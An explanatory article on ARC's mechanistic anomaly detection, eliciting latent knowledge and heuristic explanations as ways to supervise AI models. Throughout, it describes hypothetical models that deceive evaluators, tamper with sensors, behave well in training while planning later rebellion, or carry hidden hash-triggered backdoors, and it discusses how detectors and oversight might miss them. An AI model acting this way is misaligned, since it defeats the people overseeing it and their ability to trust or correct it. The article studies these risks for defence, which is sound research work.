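# Mechanistic anomaly detection and heuristic explanations as substitutes for understanding an AI model

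## Why look for a substitute for understanding a model

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposed way of supervising an AI model, in which an algorithm flags an individual output when the internal process behind it differs from the one that normally produces such outputs. Heuristic explanations are formal arguments, weaker than proofs, for why a network behaves as it does. An algorithm reads these arguments, so a person doesn't have to. Both ideas come mainly from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does mostly theoretical work on aligning future machine learning systems with human interests. Both start from the problem that people have to decide how far to trust large neural networks even though nobody can yet explain in detail why these networks do what they do.

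### Networks and their inputs

A neural network is a very long calculation. Its weights are the numbers that define the calculation. A large language model has billions of them, and after training they stay the same for every input. The activations are the intermediate results, which the network computes anew for each input. During training, an algorithm sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on examples, scoring the outputs, and adjusting each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. No engineer writes down the resulting procedure, and the weights have no labels.

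The input distribution is the range of inputs a network receives, together with how often each kind occurs. A chatbot might receive exam questions and staged scenarios in testing, then whatever people type once it is in use. Test scores measure performance on the test distribution. Applying them to the inputs the chatbot receives in use requires an assumption, and it is hard to know when that assumption is safe without knowing how the network gets its results. Paul Christiano, who founded this line of work and came back in 2026 to lead ARC, gives the example of arithmetic problems in *Returning to ARC*. He can test a current model on thousands of random maths problems and count how many it solves, but he cannot predict that count by analysing how the model works, so he cannot foresee which change in the problems would make it start failing.

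### The diamond in the vault

ARC's standard example is a burglary scenario from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). An AI guards a diamond in a building with so many sensors and actuators that no person can follow its defences. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show after a proposed sequence of actions. A search procedure tries many sequences and picks one whose forecast footage looks good, with the diamond still in place.

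Some action sequences produce good footage without keeping the diamond safe. In *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), Scott Alexander gives the example of a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. Stopping this thief and helping him look alike on camera, and the search scores sequences only by the footage, so it ranks neither above the other. This is sensor tampering, which means making the measurements look good without making the measured thing good. The model need not be malicious. The post *Core assumptions of ELK* explains that the predictor in the story only tries to predict well.

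But a predictor that gets the footage right, down to a curling corner of the photograph, is probably computing somewhere that the photograph is there. In that sense it "knows" the diamond is gone, while the people at the monitors do not. Getting this information out is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The knowledge is latent because the people asking for it cannot observe the facts directly.

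An obvious remedy is to train a second component, a reporter, that looks at the predictor's internals and answers the question "Is the diamond still there?" People would label many cases, and training would reward the reporter for matching their labels. Two different reporters could do well at this. A direct translator puts what the predictor has computed about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that. If thieves fooled the labellers in some cases, the human simulator matches the labels better than the direct translator does. Even if the labels contain no mistakes, the two score the same, so training does not favor the direct translator, which is the honest one.

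Christiano and his co-authors tried many repairs, and Alexander describes several. One is to have a clever operator stage thefts that would fool every observer and then label them correctly, so that a reporter that simulates the observers loses points. But a capable reporter could model the operator too, and would still give the wrong answer about any trick the operator had not thought of. Another repair is to favour simple reporters, because looking up the diamond's location should take less machinery than imitating a human mind. That works only if the lookup is short. A predictor that represents the world atom by atom may have no single entry for "diamond", and translating its state could then take more machinery than the imitation. When ARC announced the report, it described this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a person's as the core difficulty.

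By late 2022 Christiano had moved to a different approach, set out in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, that does not need a trained reporter. Researchers would start with a trusted set of cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is in the vault. They would find an account of how the predictor's computation produces that appearance, then check whether the same account covers a new case. The normal account might be that light bounces off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames, the footage looks the same, but it is now steady because the robber copied the diamond's appearance, which the normal account does not cover. Christiano thinks even an atom-for-atom replica would fail the check, because the normal account relies on the atoms staying put under small disturbances, and a theft is an enormous disturbance even if it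 leaves the same arrangement of atoms.

The diamond itself matters to nobody, of course. Christiano's real concern is with situations in which human beings appear to be safe.

### What good behaviour in tests leaves open

The tie between the two reporters is a general problem, which *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes as a theorem. In one of the paper's examples, an engineer labels code snippets as correct or incorrect, and a model learns to predict the labels. Even if every label is right, the model may have learned to predict either whether code is correct or whether the engineer would call it correct. These two rules agree on every training example but differ on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

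The theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the training method doesn't favor one model over another when both do equally well in training, it may produce a model that simulates the evaluator rather than an honest model. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and a model can learn to anticipate them, every fully capable model simulates the evaluator.

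The first result establishes that the outcome is possible but does not estimate its probability. The assumption that training is "indifferent" also matters, because real training methods favour some solutions over others, and the theorem would not apply if they favoured honest ones. Behaviour during training cannot by itself confirm that they do, because honest and dishonest models behave identically there. The remedies that Friedl and colleagues propose for future work include feedback that draws on a model's internals.

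A model might also behave well in training in order to pursue other goals later, which is called deceptive alignment. In Christiano's deliberately cartoonish 2022 example, a network learns to predict videos but aims to maximise the number of paperclips in the world. It predicts accurately in training because its developers would otherwise alter it. In deployment, it gives false predictions when they will help a robot rebellion. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) uses a simpler example, a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

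More testing of the same kind does little against such a model, because it has an incentive to do well on tests. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train the misbehaviour away. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) identifies deceptive alignment as a particularly dangerous case in which this might fail. The search has to find an input that convinces the model it is no longer in training, which becomes harder as models get better at telling the difference. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that current systems are already fully aware when someone is evaluating them. He adds that penalties for bad behaviour may teach a model to avoid the penalty without removing its tendency to misbehave.

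Christiano does not claim that scaled-up training will certainly lead there. He guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. This is one informed person's estimate, but it accounts for much of the interest in methods that examine more than a model's behaviour.

### Explanations for people and explanations for algorithms

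Testing a model means looking only at its outputs. It takes few resources, works on any model, and requires no theory of how networks compute. Most of what we know about current models comes from testing.

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out what each internal part of a network does and how the parts combine to produce its behaviour. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the field's explanations as causal and falsifiable, and argue that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand. In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022), Christiano offers a caricature of success in which someone finds a single neuron that switches on when the model believes a person is standing in front of the camera. That neuron would distinguish a real person from a picture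 of one, because with a picture the footage would show a face while the neuron stayed off. He does not expect anything so simple to exist. If the belief is spread over many neurons in a complicated pattern, researchers have to find that pattern.

ARC also wants to explain what happens inside a model, but doesn't require that a person be able to understand the explanation. Eric Neyman's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes an explanation in a formal language that could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. An algorithm would take it as input and compute something useful from it. Neyman contrasts this "full, algorithmic understanding" with the "partial, human understanding" that most interpretability research aims for. Christiano's 2022 post considers the modest fact that the words "happy" and "smile" tend to occur together in the output of GPT-3, a language model with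 175 billion weights. He hoped that an explanation of this fact might need no more than 175 billion parameters. No one could read such an explanation, but a computer might be able to search for it while the model trains.

Christiano argues that finding any explanation is an easier goal than finding one a person can follow, since an explanation that a person can follow would satisfy both goals. He concedes that ARC's goal could turn out to be harder, because its explanations must satisfy a formal standard that a persuasive story about neurons might not meet. A human reader can notice that an explanation is silly. If nobody reads the explanation, trust in it has to come from the mathematical definition of a good explanation and the algorithm that applies it, and ARC is still working on the definition.

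Neither mechanistic interpretability nor ARC's approach has shown much practical success. In the comments on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024), an ARC researcher wrote that mechanistic interpretability had produced very little that beats simpler methods on practical tasks, and described ARC's own approach as similarly unproven.

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, also from 2024, states the general goal of having an algorithm use explanations, which is to verify that a network will not behave dangerously in situations no one has foreseen. In practice, this involves two separate tasks.

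### Judging one output and estimating rare ones

Anomaly detection helps someone decide whether to act on a single output from the model, such as a plan for the vault with reassuring forecast footage. The algorithm compares the process behind this output with the process behind the trusted set. The same comparison might catch the paperclip maximiser, because its answers in training vary with its beliefs about the videos while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed, but when it rebels, its answers vary because its strategy changes.

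Low probability estimation means estimating how often a model, over a whole distribution of inputs, does something too rare to appear in samples. It usually takes place before anyone relies on the model. A catastrophe detector *C* is a classifier that returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other. If *M(x)* is the model's output on input *x*, the goal is to estimate the average of *C(M(x))* over the input distribution.

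Sampling works badly for this when the average is tiny. If a model fails catastrophically once in a million queries, a developer who tests it on 10,000 random inputs has about a 99% chance of seeing no failure. At a billion queries a day, it would fail about a thousand times daily. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same observation that with billions of queries a day, even rare worst-case behaviours will occur. Hilton adds that a failure that is rare on one distribution can become much more common when the distribution shifts. The 2032 model is the extreme case, because it never fails on any input that looks like 2026.

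An explanation might help because it does not require anyone to find the bad input first. For example, a model might misbehave only when a cryptographic hash of its input equals one particular 40-bit string. The hash function scrambles the input so thoroughly that no one can work backwards from the result, so searching for the trigger is close to hopeless. Someone who could see the mechanism could still treat the scrambled bits as coin flips and estimate the chance of a match at one in 2<sup>40</sup>, or roughly one in a trillion.

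ARC's focus has shifted between these jobs. In 2022, its plans centred on anomaly detection. In June 2026, Michael Winer wrote in ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that anomaly detection was an optional ingredient and that ARC had mostly deprioritized it. ARC's main focus had become estimating the probability of catastrophe and then training the model to lower that estimate.

### What people do when they oversee a model

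Human oversight is people's ability to review what an AI system does, block an action before it takes effect, halt the system, and retrain it. Oversight takes time and attention, and reviewing also requires that the reviewer can tell a good output from a bad one. In the vault example, reviewers already can't do this, because they have only the footage. Christiano expects monitoring to break down at some point because people will no longer be able to recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out.

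How much oversight a model needs depends on what it might do when nobody is checking. Suppose two models have passed all the same tests, but one of them would help a thief. The test results give no reason to watch one more closely than the other, but the models' internals differ. If an algorithm could detect that difference, reviewers could spend less time on ordinary outputs and more on flagged ones. A trustworthy estimate of the catastrophe rate would also help them decide how many outputs to check. Whether such evidence could ever be strong enough to justify relaxing oversight depends on how well the methods work.

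Even a perfect anomaly detector helps only if people can respond to what it flags. Under Christiano's 2022 plan, developers who receive a flag shut the system down and retrain it on the flagged case. He names two situations in which this would not be enough. Shutting the system down might itself cause a catastrophe if it was running something that cannot stop. Or people might look at the flagged case and still be unable to judge whether the output was good, so they would have nothing to retrain the model on.

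## What a mechanistic anomaly is

An algorithm needs a more exact definition of what it means for the diamond to appear on camera "for the usual reason". In ARC's 2022 post on anomaly detection, which describes joint work with his colleague Mark Xu, Christiano restated this as a question about a function, a dataset and a new input.

### A function, a trusted set and a new input

The function *f* combines an AI model with some property of its output, such as whether the forecast footage shows a safe diamond. It takes an input, such as a sequence of actions for the vault's machinery, and returns one number. The trusted set *D* contains inputs on which people believe that *f* takes its values for acceptable reasons. Over *D*, *f* varies around its average, E[*f*]. For a new input *x*\*, Christiano asks how much of the difference *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*] comes from the normal reasons, meaning those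 that explain the variation on *D*, and how much comes from something new.

Suppose *f* is the probability the model assigns to the diamond staying on camera. On the trusted set it averages 0.70, and it is higher when the door is locked and lower when a thief is near. For a new plan the model returns 0.98. If a locked door and the absence of a thief explain the extra 0.28, the prediction is not anomalous. If they explain only 0.05 of it, the other 0.23 comes from something that made little difference on the trusted set, and someone should look at the plan.

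By a "mechanistic" explanation, Christiano means one that refers only to the model's weights and the input distribution, since the weights determine what the model does with any input once training is over. This excludes what he calls the teleological explanation, such as that a predictor forecasts stable diamonds because training rewarded it for matching reality, where diamonds stay put. Two models can therefore make identical forecasts that have different mechanistic explanations. A simple predictor might treat objects as basic things that persist, while in a more elaborate one a persisting diamond might be a complicated consequence of simulated physics.

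The choice of *f* matters too. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Xu stressed that the detector would look for novelty only in why one chosen quantity came out as it did, not in everything an AI does.

### Odd inputs and odd mechanisms

Xu explains ordinary anomaly detection, an old technique, with the example of a factory. The managers know that the average widget is good but have no definition of a bad one, so they measure every widget and hold back any that lies several standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. Applied to an AI model, this technique would flag inputs that look different from earlier ones. A mechanistic detector should instead flag inputs that the model *handles* differently from earlier ones. Either detector can flag an input that the other does not.

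A model that learned to add in training might receive numbers larger than any it has seen. A detector that checks the size of the numbers would flag them. If the model still adds them with the algorithm it learned, Xu wants the mechanistic detector not to flag them.

Christiano's post illustrates the opposite case with a test world built on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A small pattern called a glider can move diagonally across this grid. Two sensors stand 50 rows and 50 columns apart. In the trusted set, whenever the far sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the near one, a single glider has travelled from one to the other. In the new case, two separate gliders enter from the edge and happen to hit the sensors 200 steps apart. The readings match the trusted cases exactly, and each glider is unremarkable, so a detector that looks for odd inputs or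 odd readings has little evidence of an anomaly. A mechanistic detector should flag the case because no single glider travelled between the sensors.

Jenner (2024), in *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection*, takes "mechanistic" to describe the anomalies rather than the detection method. The detector can use any method that works, even one as crude as the widget inspection, provided it finds a difference in how the model got its answer.

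### Flagging a case without knowing which reasons are bad

The explanation for a large network's behaviour will rarely consist of a single heuristic. Christiano imagines a thousand, each of which leads the model to forecast a steady picture in some circumstances. A few of them may be bad, such as one that predicts what a camera will show after somebody has tampered with it, and nobody knows which ones these are because nobody reads the explanation. Collecting a trusted set without any tampering doesn't solve this, because tampering may still have had some small probability under the conditions that produced the set, and the best explanation would then include it. A detector that only checked whether the whole explanation covers a new case could therefore miss a theft.

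Christiano's answer is to assume the worst about which reasons are good. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find an explanation for the behaviour on *D*, for example for how often the diamond appears safe.
2. Choose a small number ε that is larger than the share of this behaviour that bad reasons produce on *D*.
3. Consider the sub-explanations, each of which keeps some of the mechanisms in the full explanation and ignores the others. Call a sub-explanation "plausibly good" if it still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on *D*.
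4. For the new input *x*\*, find the plausibly good sub-explanation that accounts for the least of what the model did. If it fails to account for the behaviour, flag *x*\*.

The procedure relies on the sub-explanation made up of exactly the good reasons, even though nobody can identify it. Bad reasons produce less than ε of the behaviour on *D*, so this sub-explanation produces more than 1 − ε of it and counts as plausibly good. It fails to account for a case of tampering. Step 4 looks for the worst plausibly good sub-explanation, so it finds this failure or a bigger one. People therefore need only an upper limit on how common the bad reasons are, not a list of them.

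A small example shows how much depends on ε. Suppose the diamond can appear safe for four reasons, only one of which applies in any given case. Among the trusted cases where it appears safe, no thief came 60% of the time, the lock held 30% of the time, a guard intervened 9.95% of the time, and somebody tampered with the cameras 0.05% of the time.

| ε | Share of the behaviour that a sub-explanation must cover | What it can leave out | What the procedure flags |
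|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | tampering | tampering |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | tampering, the guard, or both | tampering and the guard |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | nothing | nothing |

With ε at 0.001, the three harmless reasons cover 0.9995 of the behaviour, which is enough, so the procedure flags tampering. A sub-explanation without the guard covers at most 0.9005, which is too little, so cases with the guard pass. If ε is raised to 0.1, a coverage of 0.9005 is enough, and the procedure also flags every case in which the guard stepped in, or about one trusted case in ten. If ε is lowered to 0.0001, even 0.9995 is too little, so every plausibly good sub-explanation has to include tampering, and the theft passes as normal.

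When reasons are as separate as this, the procedure amounts to flagging any case whose reason has a share of ε or less. Any ε from 0.0005 up to just below 0.0995 would give the right answers here. The range is this wide only because the guard is 199 times as common as tampering. If there were also a harmless reason with a share of 0.0002, no ε would work, because any value that catches tampering would also flag the harmless reason. The procedure has no independent test of whether a reason is bad, so it relies on bad reasons being rarer in the trusted set than good ones.

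In Christiano's extreme version, ε is one in a billion and a billion equally important factors produce the behaviour, perhaps a billion different kinds of object permanence. Each factor is rare enough to leave out of the explanation, so the detector can't distinguish any of them from tampering and would flag every case. He considers such false alarms mild and manageable. Developers could use a smaller ε, which requires a cleaner trusted set, or have the AI propose plans whose mix of reasons is closer to the normal mix. But the frequency of these false alarms depends on how finely an explanation divides the behaviour, and nobody can say how finely until there is an agreed definition of an explanation.

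Real mechanisms also overlap, and several can contribute to one output. When they do, Step 4 gives a fraction, the smallest part of the behaviour that plausibly good reasons explain. In Xu's example, two sensors each glitch occasionally, but both glitch together in only one trusted case in a thousand. Assuming that joint glitches never happen loses a thousandth of the explanation on the trusted set, but all of it in a new case where both sensors glitch. This kind of mismatch is the sign that something different is going on.

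It's less obvious that the procedure could catch a deceptive model, because the model may have been reasoning deceptively throughout training. Vikrant Varma objected in the comments on ARC's post that if deceptive reasoning shaped the outputs on the trusted set, it belongs in the explanation. Christiano replied with the example of a model that considers on every input whether to tell the truth or turn on its developers, and in training always concludes that it should tell the truth. A sub-explanation can replace this conclusion with the constant "tell the truth" and still account for everything on the trusted set. If the model later concludes that it should turn on its developers, the sub-explanation no longer accounts for its output, and the procedure flags the output.

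Xu and Filan discussed a similar model that checks the date and attacks on day 50, after training that covered only the first 40 days. Any argument for why it behaved well in training has to include the fact that the date check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, which is enough to raise a flag even if nobody can tell what the model will do next. Xu conceded that a harmless first-time change, such as a new year, could also raise a flag.

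### What the procedure assumes

The trusted set has to be clean enough, and choosing an ε above the share of bad reasons requires some idea of how large that share is. If people could check cases perfectly, they could use random sampling to put an upper limit on it. Finding no tampering in about 3,000 randomly drawn cases would give 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.001, and finding none in a million would lower the limit to about three in a million. But this calculation assumes that the checks are right, and the vault is a problem because a good enough theft fools every sensor.

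Xu says he does not quite know how to establish that a clean set is clean. One idea he mentions is starting from a network with random weights, whose actions are too incoherent to hack all the sensors, so when the diamond appears safe under its control, it is safe. Researchers could then check whether the trained model's good results occur for the same reasons. Another way is to collect cases under conditions simple enough for people to follow everything that happens, but such a set leaves out much of what the model will later encounter.

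The explanation also has to divide into parts, with tampering and honest protection in different ones. Ramana Kumar doubted that it would. The model's notion of a persisting object might be alien to us and might cover both a diamond that stays put and one that a thief has replaced, so the explanation would apply equally well to either. Christiano answered that some explanations can cover both cases without harm, as long as at least one covers the trusted set and fails on the theft. He asked for a concrete example in which none does, and said he could not find one himself. His failure to find one is only weak evidence for his view, because it is hard to build a counterexample while "explanation" has no exact definition.

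Finally, a mechanism has to be something general that the search can only keep or drop as a whole, not case by case. Christiano says that forming a sub-explanation should resemble picking terms out of a sum rather than training a classifier that can sort individual cases arbitrarily. Otherwise, for any *x*\*, one could construct a sub-explanation that covers every trusted case and leaves out *x*\*. It would count as plausibly good but fail on *x*\*, so the procedure would flag every new input.

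Charlie Steiner raised a different worry in the comments on ARC's post, that if spotting anomalies takes a clever AI, that AI needs supervision too, perhaps from a third. Christiano replied that there isn't supposed to be a second AI. Finding an explanation, and then finding a sub-explanation that fails on the new input, are problems in NP, which roughly means that a computer can quickly check a proposed answer. People could therefore use the results of a powerful search without trusting whatever did the searching.

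This reply works when the search produces a sub-explanation that fails on the new input, because anyone can then confirm that the flag is correct by the procedure's own standard. But if the search produces nothing, a quick check cannot show whether no such sub-explanation exists or the search missed it.

### Backdoors as a test case

Nobody can run this procedure on a real vault, so researchers need test cases where they know the right answer. Christiano's favourite is the backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently on certain inputs. Researchers train a model to do a task on a clean dataset and also to return large numbers whenever the trigger is present. The backdoor should have almost no effect on the clean data. When the model returns a large number on a new input, the detector has to determine whether the backdoor caused it.

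A backdoored model has two clearly different mechanisms, because someone added the second one. The experimenter knows which inputs carry the trigger, so scoring a detector is easy, and even a very small model can have a backdoor. The test is harder if the defender commits to a detection method before the attacker chooses how to insert the backdoor. Xu told a reader that this order prevents a detector from succeeding by memorising the known attacks. Christiano wrote that he would change his view of how well people can tell mechanisms apart if a defender reliably won this game between defender and attacker, and ARC researchers later proved theorems about versions of it.

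Looking for a backdoor in a model "at rest" is a different task. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, participants received models that might contain a backdoor and had to say which ones did, or reconstruct the trigger. Christiano expects finding a backdoor this way to be very difficult, and recognising an attack when it arrives to be "radically easier".

For example, searching for the trigger is close to hopeless when the model hides it behind a 40-bit hash. But once an attacker sends a triggering input, the activations contain the result of a comparison that was negative on every trusted case and is now positive. The detector still has to notice this change, but it is examining one run of the model instead of searching every possible input.

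Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (2024), also think that judging each input is more tractable than extracting triggers, and "arguably sufficient". A backdoor does no damage until something triggers it. The drawback is that the warning comes at the last moment, so people must be able to hold back the output while they investigate.

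Backdoors are an imperfect stand-in for deceptive alignment. Jenner and his co-authors point out that whoever plants a backdoor explicitly trains the model to misbehave on the trigger, while a scheming model would misbehave without ever having done so in training. Some defences work only against backdoors. For example, developers can often weaken a backdoor by training the model further on trusted data, but this wouldn't work on a scheming model, which has already behaved well in training on similar data.

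### One behaviour with two mechanisms

A planted backdoor is also more artificial than the distinctions that matter in the vault. Christiano therefore suggested looking for behaviours that an ordinary language model already produces in more than one way. The detector gets many cases where the familiar mechanism produces the behaviour, then has to separate new cases of that kind from cases where the other mechanism produces it. His 2022 post gives five examples.

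| Behaviour | Familiar mechanism | Other mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| A character in a story gets a factual question wrong | The model doesn't know the answer | The model thinks the character doesn't know, or would lie |
| Someone gives consistent answers to a question asked in two forms | The model recognises that it is the same question | The model gives the same answer twice by coincidence |
| A character screams | The model thinks the character is scared | The model thinks the character is excited |
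| The model says that at least one of two statements is true | It believes the first statement | It believes the second statement |
| After an event at 12:03, the model puts another at 12:04 | It thinks the events were a minute apart | It thinks the second event was due almost exactly 24 hours after the first |

The scream is the simplest of these examples. The same word appears in both cases, and neither story has to be unusual, but the model has inferred different things about the character. Both cases are harmless, so they are a fair test of whether a detector can separate mechanisms, but they don't show whether separating them would catch harm.

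Christiano places toy worlds, such as the one with the gliders, between these examples and the vault. In another toy world, a robot can push rocks around a grid, where a diamond sits on a pressure plate in view of two cameras. The detector has to tell whether the readings look right because the diamond stayed in place, or because the robot moved diamond-coloured objects in front of the cameras and something of the right weight onto the plate. He expects that a classifier could be trained to tell these cases apart, because in worlds this simple there is little reason for a human simulator to be easier to learn than a direct translator. The interesting question is whether an anomaly detector could do it from the trusted cases alone.

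### Jenner's version

Jenner, who was not affiliated with ARC, explains the idea with much less reliance on formal explanations. He starts from the goal of useful AI systems that never do anything too bad, and relaxes it in two ways. First, developers would flag bad outputs as they occur, rather than having to remove all bad behaviour beforehand. Second, they would flag any output with unusual reasons behind it, whether or not it is bad, in the hope that every bad output has such reasons. Some harmless outputs will also be flagged, which he often finds acceptable if there aren't too many.

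He illustrates this with a simplified predictor for the vault. The network first predicts which of three things will happen: the diamond is safe, a thief has taken it and put up a screen that shows it in place, or a thief has taken it and left no screen. It then uses this prediction to compute the camera image, which is the same in the first two cases. Suppose researchers study the network only on inputs where they are sure there is no tampering. They identify the parts that matter on those inputs and leave the rest unexplored because it never seems to do anything.

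On another untampered input, each value in the parts the researchers know follows from the values that feed into it. When a thief puts up a screen, an unexplored part determines the image, and at some point the network computes a value that the known parts don't account for. The researchers can detect this without knowing what the unexplored part does. Jenner's main observation is that they don't need to know what the *known* parts do either. They could run the same check after deleting every label, such as "the diamond is safe", and keeping only the record of which parts mattered and how they connect.

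A detector of this kind therefore doesn't require a person to understand the network, and its "explanation" can be much cruder than ARC's formal arguments. One option is to search automatically for the part of the network that accounts for its behaviour on trusted inputs. Another is to record the activations on trusted inputs, fit a bell-shaped probability distribution to them, and flag any new input whose activations are too improbable. The second method treats the activations as a list of numbers and ignores how the network computes them. Jenner considers such methods somewhat unprincipled but expects them to be hard to beat.

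*Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* describes a task with a function, usually a neural network, and two sets of inputs. The function's behaviour is assumed to be normal on the trusted inputs, while the untrusted inputs may be normal or anomalous. The detector may see untrusted inputs in advance, but without labels, because with labels this would be an ordinary classification problem.

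### How settled the idea is

Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels wrote in 2024 that there was no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism, and that finding a definition was arguably the biggest part of the problem. They relied on intuition about what should count as anomalous, and hoped that a standard collection of examples could partly make up for the missing definition. Experimenters can make progress that way, but a detector that does well on the collection is not guaranteed to work on cases outside it.

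Kumar questioned whether the definition ARC wanted would achieve anything. In the comments on ARC's post, he called the approach unfalsifiable. Refuting it would require a case where the predictor "knows" that the diamond is gone while the usual explanation for a safe-looking diamond still applies. But if knowing that the diamond is gone just means that the usual explanation no longer applies, no such case can exist, and ARC would have redefined the problem without solving it.

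Christiano replied that the plan could fail at many points. Researchers might find no suitable notion of explanation, no efficient way to find explanations, or so many possible sub-explanations that the detector raises too many false alarms. Critics could also look for a model that carries out a complex plan to tamper with the sensors even though no heuristic argument distinguishes this from its normal behaviour. They could do so without settling what the model "knows". Once ARC had a working method, anyone could test it on backdoors and real sensor tampering. He compared the situation to a three-step plan whose third step is hard to judge before the first is complete. He seems to be right that the approach is falsifiable in principle, but in practice his tests depend on a definition of explanation that ARC did not have in 2022.

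At that time ARC devoted about a third of its research to detecting anomalies, assuming that suitable explanations were available, and the team was working on a special case of backdoor detection. The following year, Xu told Filan that they would most likely "just get nothing". He thought that if the approach worked at all, it would probably work for both deceptive alignment and sensor tampering.

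There was still no definition by June 2026. Michael Winer, speaking for himself in ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, wrote that the hope sounds sensible in English but that nobody had turned it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". He could not begin to spell out how such a detector would work, and had the impression that nobody else at ARC could either. The arithmetic of ε is still exact once someone supplies a list of reasons and their probabilities, but there is no general way to get such a list from a network.

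Winer still thinks that a working detector would cure both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic that such a detector is possible. But ARC mostly set the work aside while it tried to understand why models perform well. Christiano gives a similar account in *Returning to ARC*. He still believes that explanations will let developers train models on the causes of good-looking observations and not just on the observations, but ARC has spent little time on this recently because he expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all.

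## Unusual behaviour and harmful behaviour

A detector of unusual mechanisms protects people only to the extent that unusual mechanisms and harmful outcomes occur together. When Xu explained the idea on AXRP, Filan (2023) suggested that an AI might do something good that it had never done before, causing a false alarm, or do something terrible through its usual reasoning, which the detector would miss. Xu agreed that this was "the heart of the issue".

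### A new way to keep the diamond safe

In ARC's 2022 post, Christiano describes three ways the vault's sensors could report that the diamond is safe: nobody tries to steal it, a clever defence stops a thief, or a thief takes it and tampers with the sensors. His procedure flags a case when the common reasons on the trusted set might not cover it. He thought it could probably distinguish tampering from a successful defence, but it may be just as good at distinguishing a successful defence from a night with no attempted robbery. If the trusted set contains no attempted robberies, the AI's first clever defence is a new reason for the diamond to be there, so the detector flags it just as it would flag a hacked camera. Christiano considers this a much more severe problem than occasional false alarms on ordinary cases.

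Commenting on ARC's post, the user Vaniver argued that the important cases usually look like this. For example, nobody has a trusted set of successful cures for a cancer that is still incurable, so a new drug cannot work for the normal reason. Christiano replied that the patient should *appear on camera* for the normal reason but doesn't have to *stay healthy* for the normal reason, and his repair depends on this distinction.

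One former ARC researcher, who later wrote sceptically about the organisation's plans, gives a more extreme example in which a robber builds a swarm of nanobots to carry off the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond drops back into place before it has left the vault. Nothing in the trusted set involved nanobots. The AI has done its job, but it is hard to define "the usual reason" in a way that includes this rescue and still excludes a hacked camera.

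He said that everyone at ARC accepted that a detector working only from trusted cases would raise some false alarms of this kind, but that they disagreed about how many. He expected one whenever a robber used a slightly different drill, while his colleagues expected them only for more outlandish events. He wasn't sure this was a real disagreement, because ARC had no algorithm whose false alarms anyone could count.

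The answer also depends on how much the world changes after developers collect the trusted set. Xu splits the problem in two. In the easier half, new cases come from the same distribution as the trusted ones, and the detector can flag every mechanism it hasn't seen. A harmless mechanism missing from a large trusted set is probably rare, so it will seldom cause a false alarm. When it does, people can inspect the case and add the mechanism to the approved list. But thousands of harmless mechanisms, each equally rare, would together cause false alarms thousands of times as often as one would.

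Detection is harder when the AI faces situations unlike those in the trusted set. Filan asked about an AI journalist that has to report on a coup whose leader calls it off after 24 hours. Xu hoped that a detector would not flag the AI as long as it still reported what its cameras showed, but would flag it if it began inventing a story out of loyalty to one side. Filan then asked about an AI military commander facing the same coup. The commander has to think about a problem it has never considered, and its reasoning resembles its earlier reasoning only at a very general level. Xu accepted this as a valid objection.

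Christiano continued anyway for several reasons. An AI restricted to familiar mechanisms could still be superhuman, because its plans might be beyond human understanding even if the camera still showed the diamond for the ordinary reason. For deceptive alignment, it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation and have people review it. He thought the most important reason was that the method might be fixable.

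### Using two sensors to locate the diamond

Xu sums up the repaired method with a slogan: the diamond should appear on camera for the normal reason, but be in the vault for any reason. One way to attempt this is to have the detector examine less of the system. Xu imagines a policy that chooses an action, a predictor that forecasts what the cameras will show, and a classifier that checks the forecast for a diamond. If the detector leaves out the policy, it won't flag an action just because the policy chose it in an unusual way.

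In Filan's test case, the devil appears and the AI can keep the diamond only by beating him at chess. If the policy is left out, the detector doesn't react to the AI never having thought about chess. But the forecast that the diamond will be safe now depends on a chess game instead of walls that keep robbers out. Xu conceded that this was probably a different mechanism too.

Christiano thinks this can't be fixed with a single sensor. "Whatever normally makes the camera show a diamond" could refer to any point on the path from the quiet night to the picture, and the camera's readings alone don't determine which point people care about. A second sensor narrows it down. Suppose a pressure plate under the diamond registers its weight, and the diamond is present in half the trusted cases. Each sensor then gives a positive reading half the time. If the readings were unrelated, both would be positive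 in a quarter of cases, but both are positive in half. The excess of 0.25 is their covariance, a measure of how much two quantities vary together, and it exists because both sensors respond to the same diamond. The fix uses this shared cause to define "the diamond is safe".

The repaired procedure adds one requirement to the original:

1. Consider only the sub-explanations that account for at least 1 − ε of the *joint* reading, "camera and plate both positive", on the trusted set.
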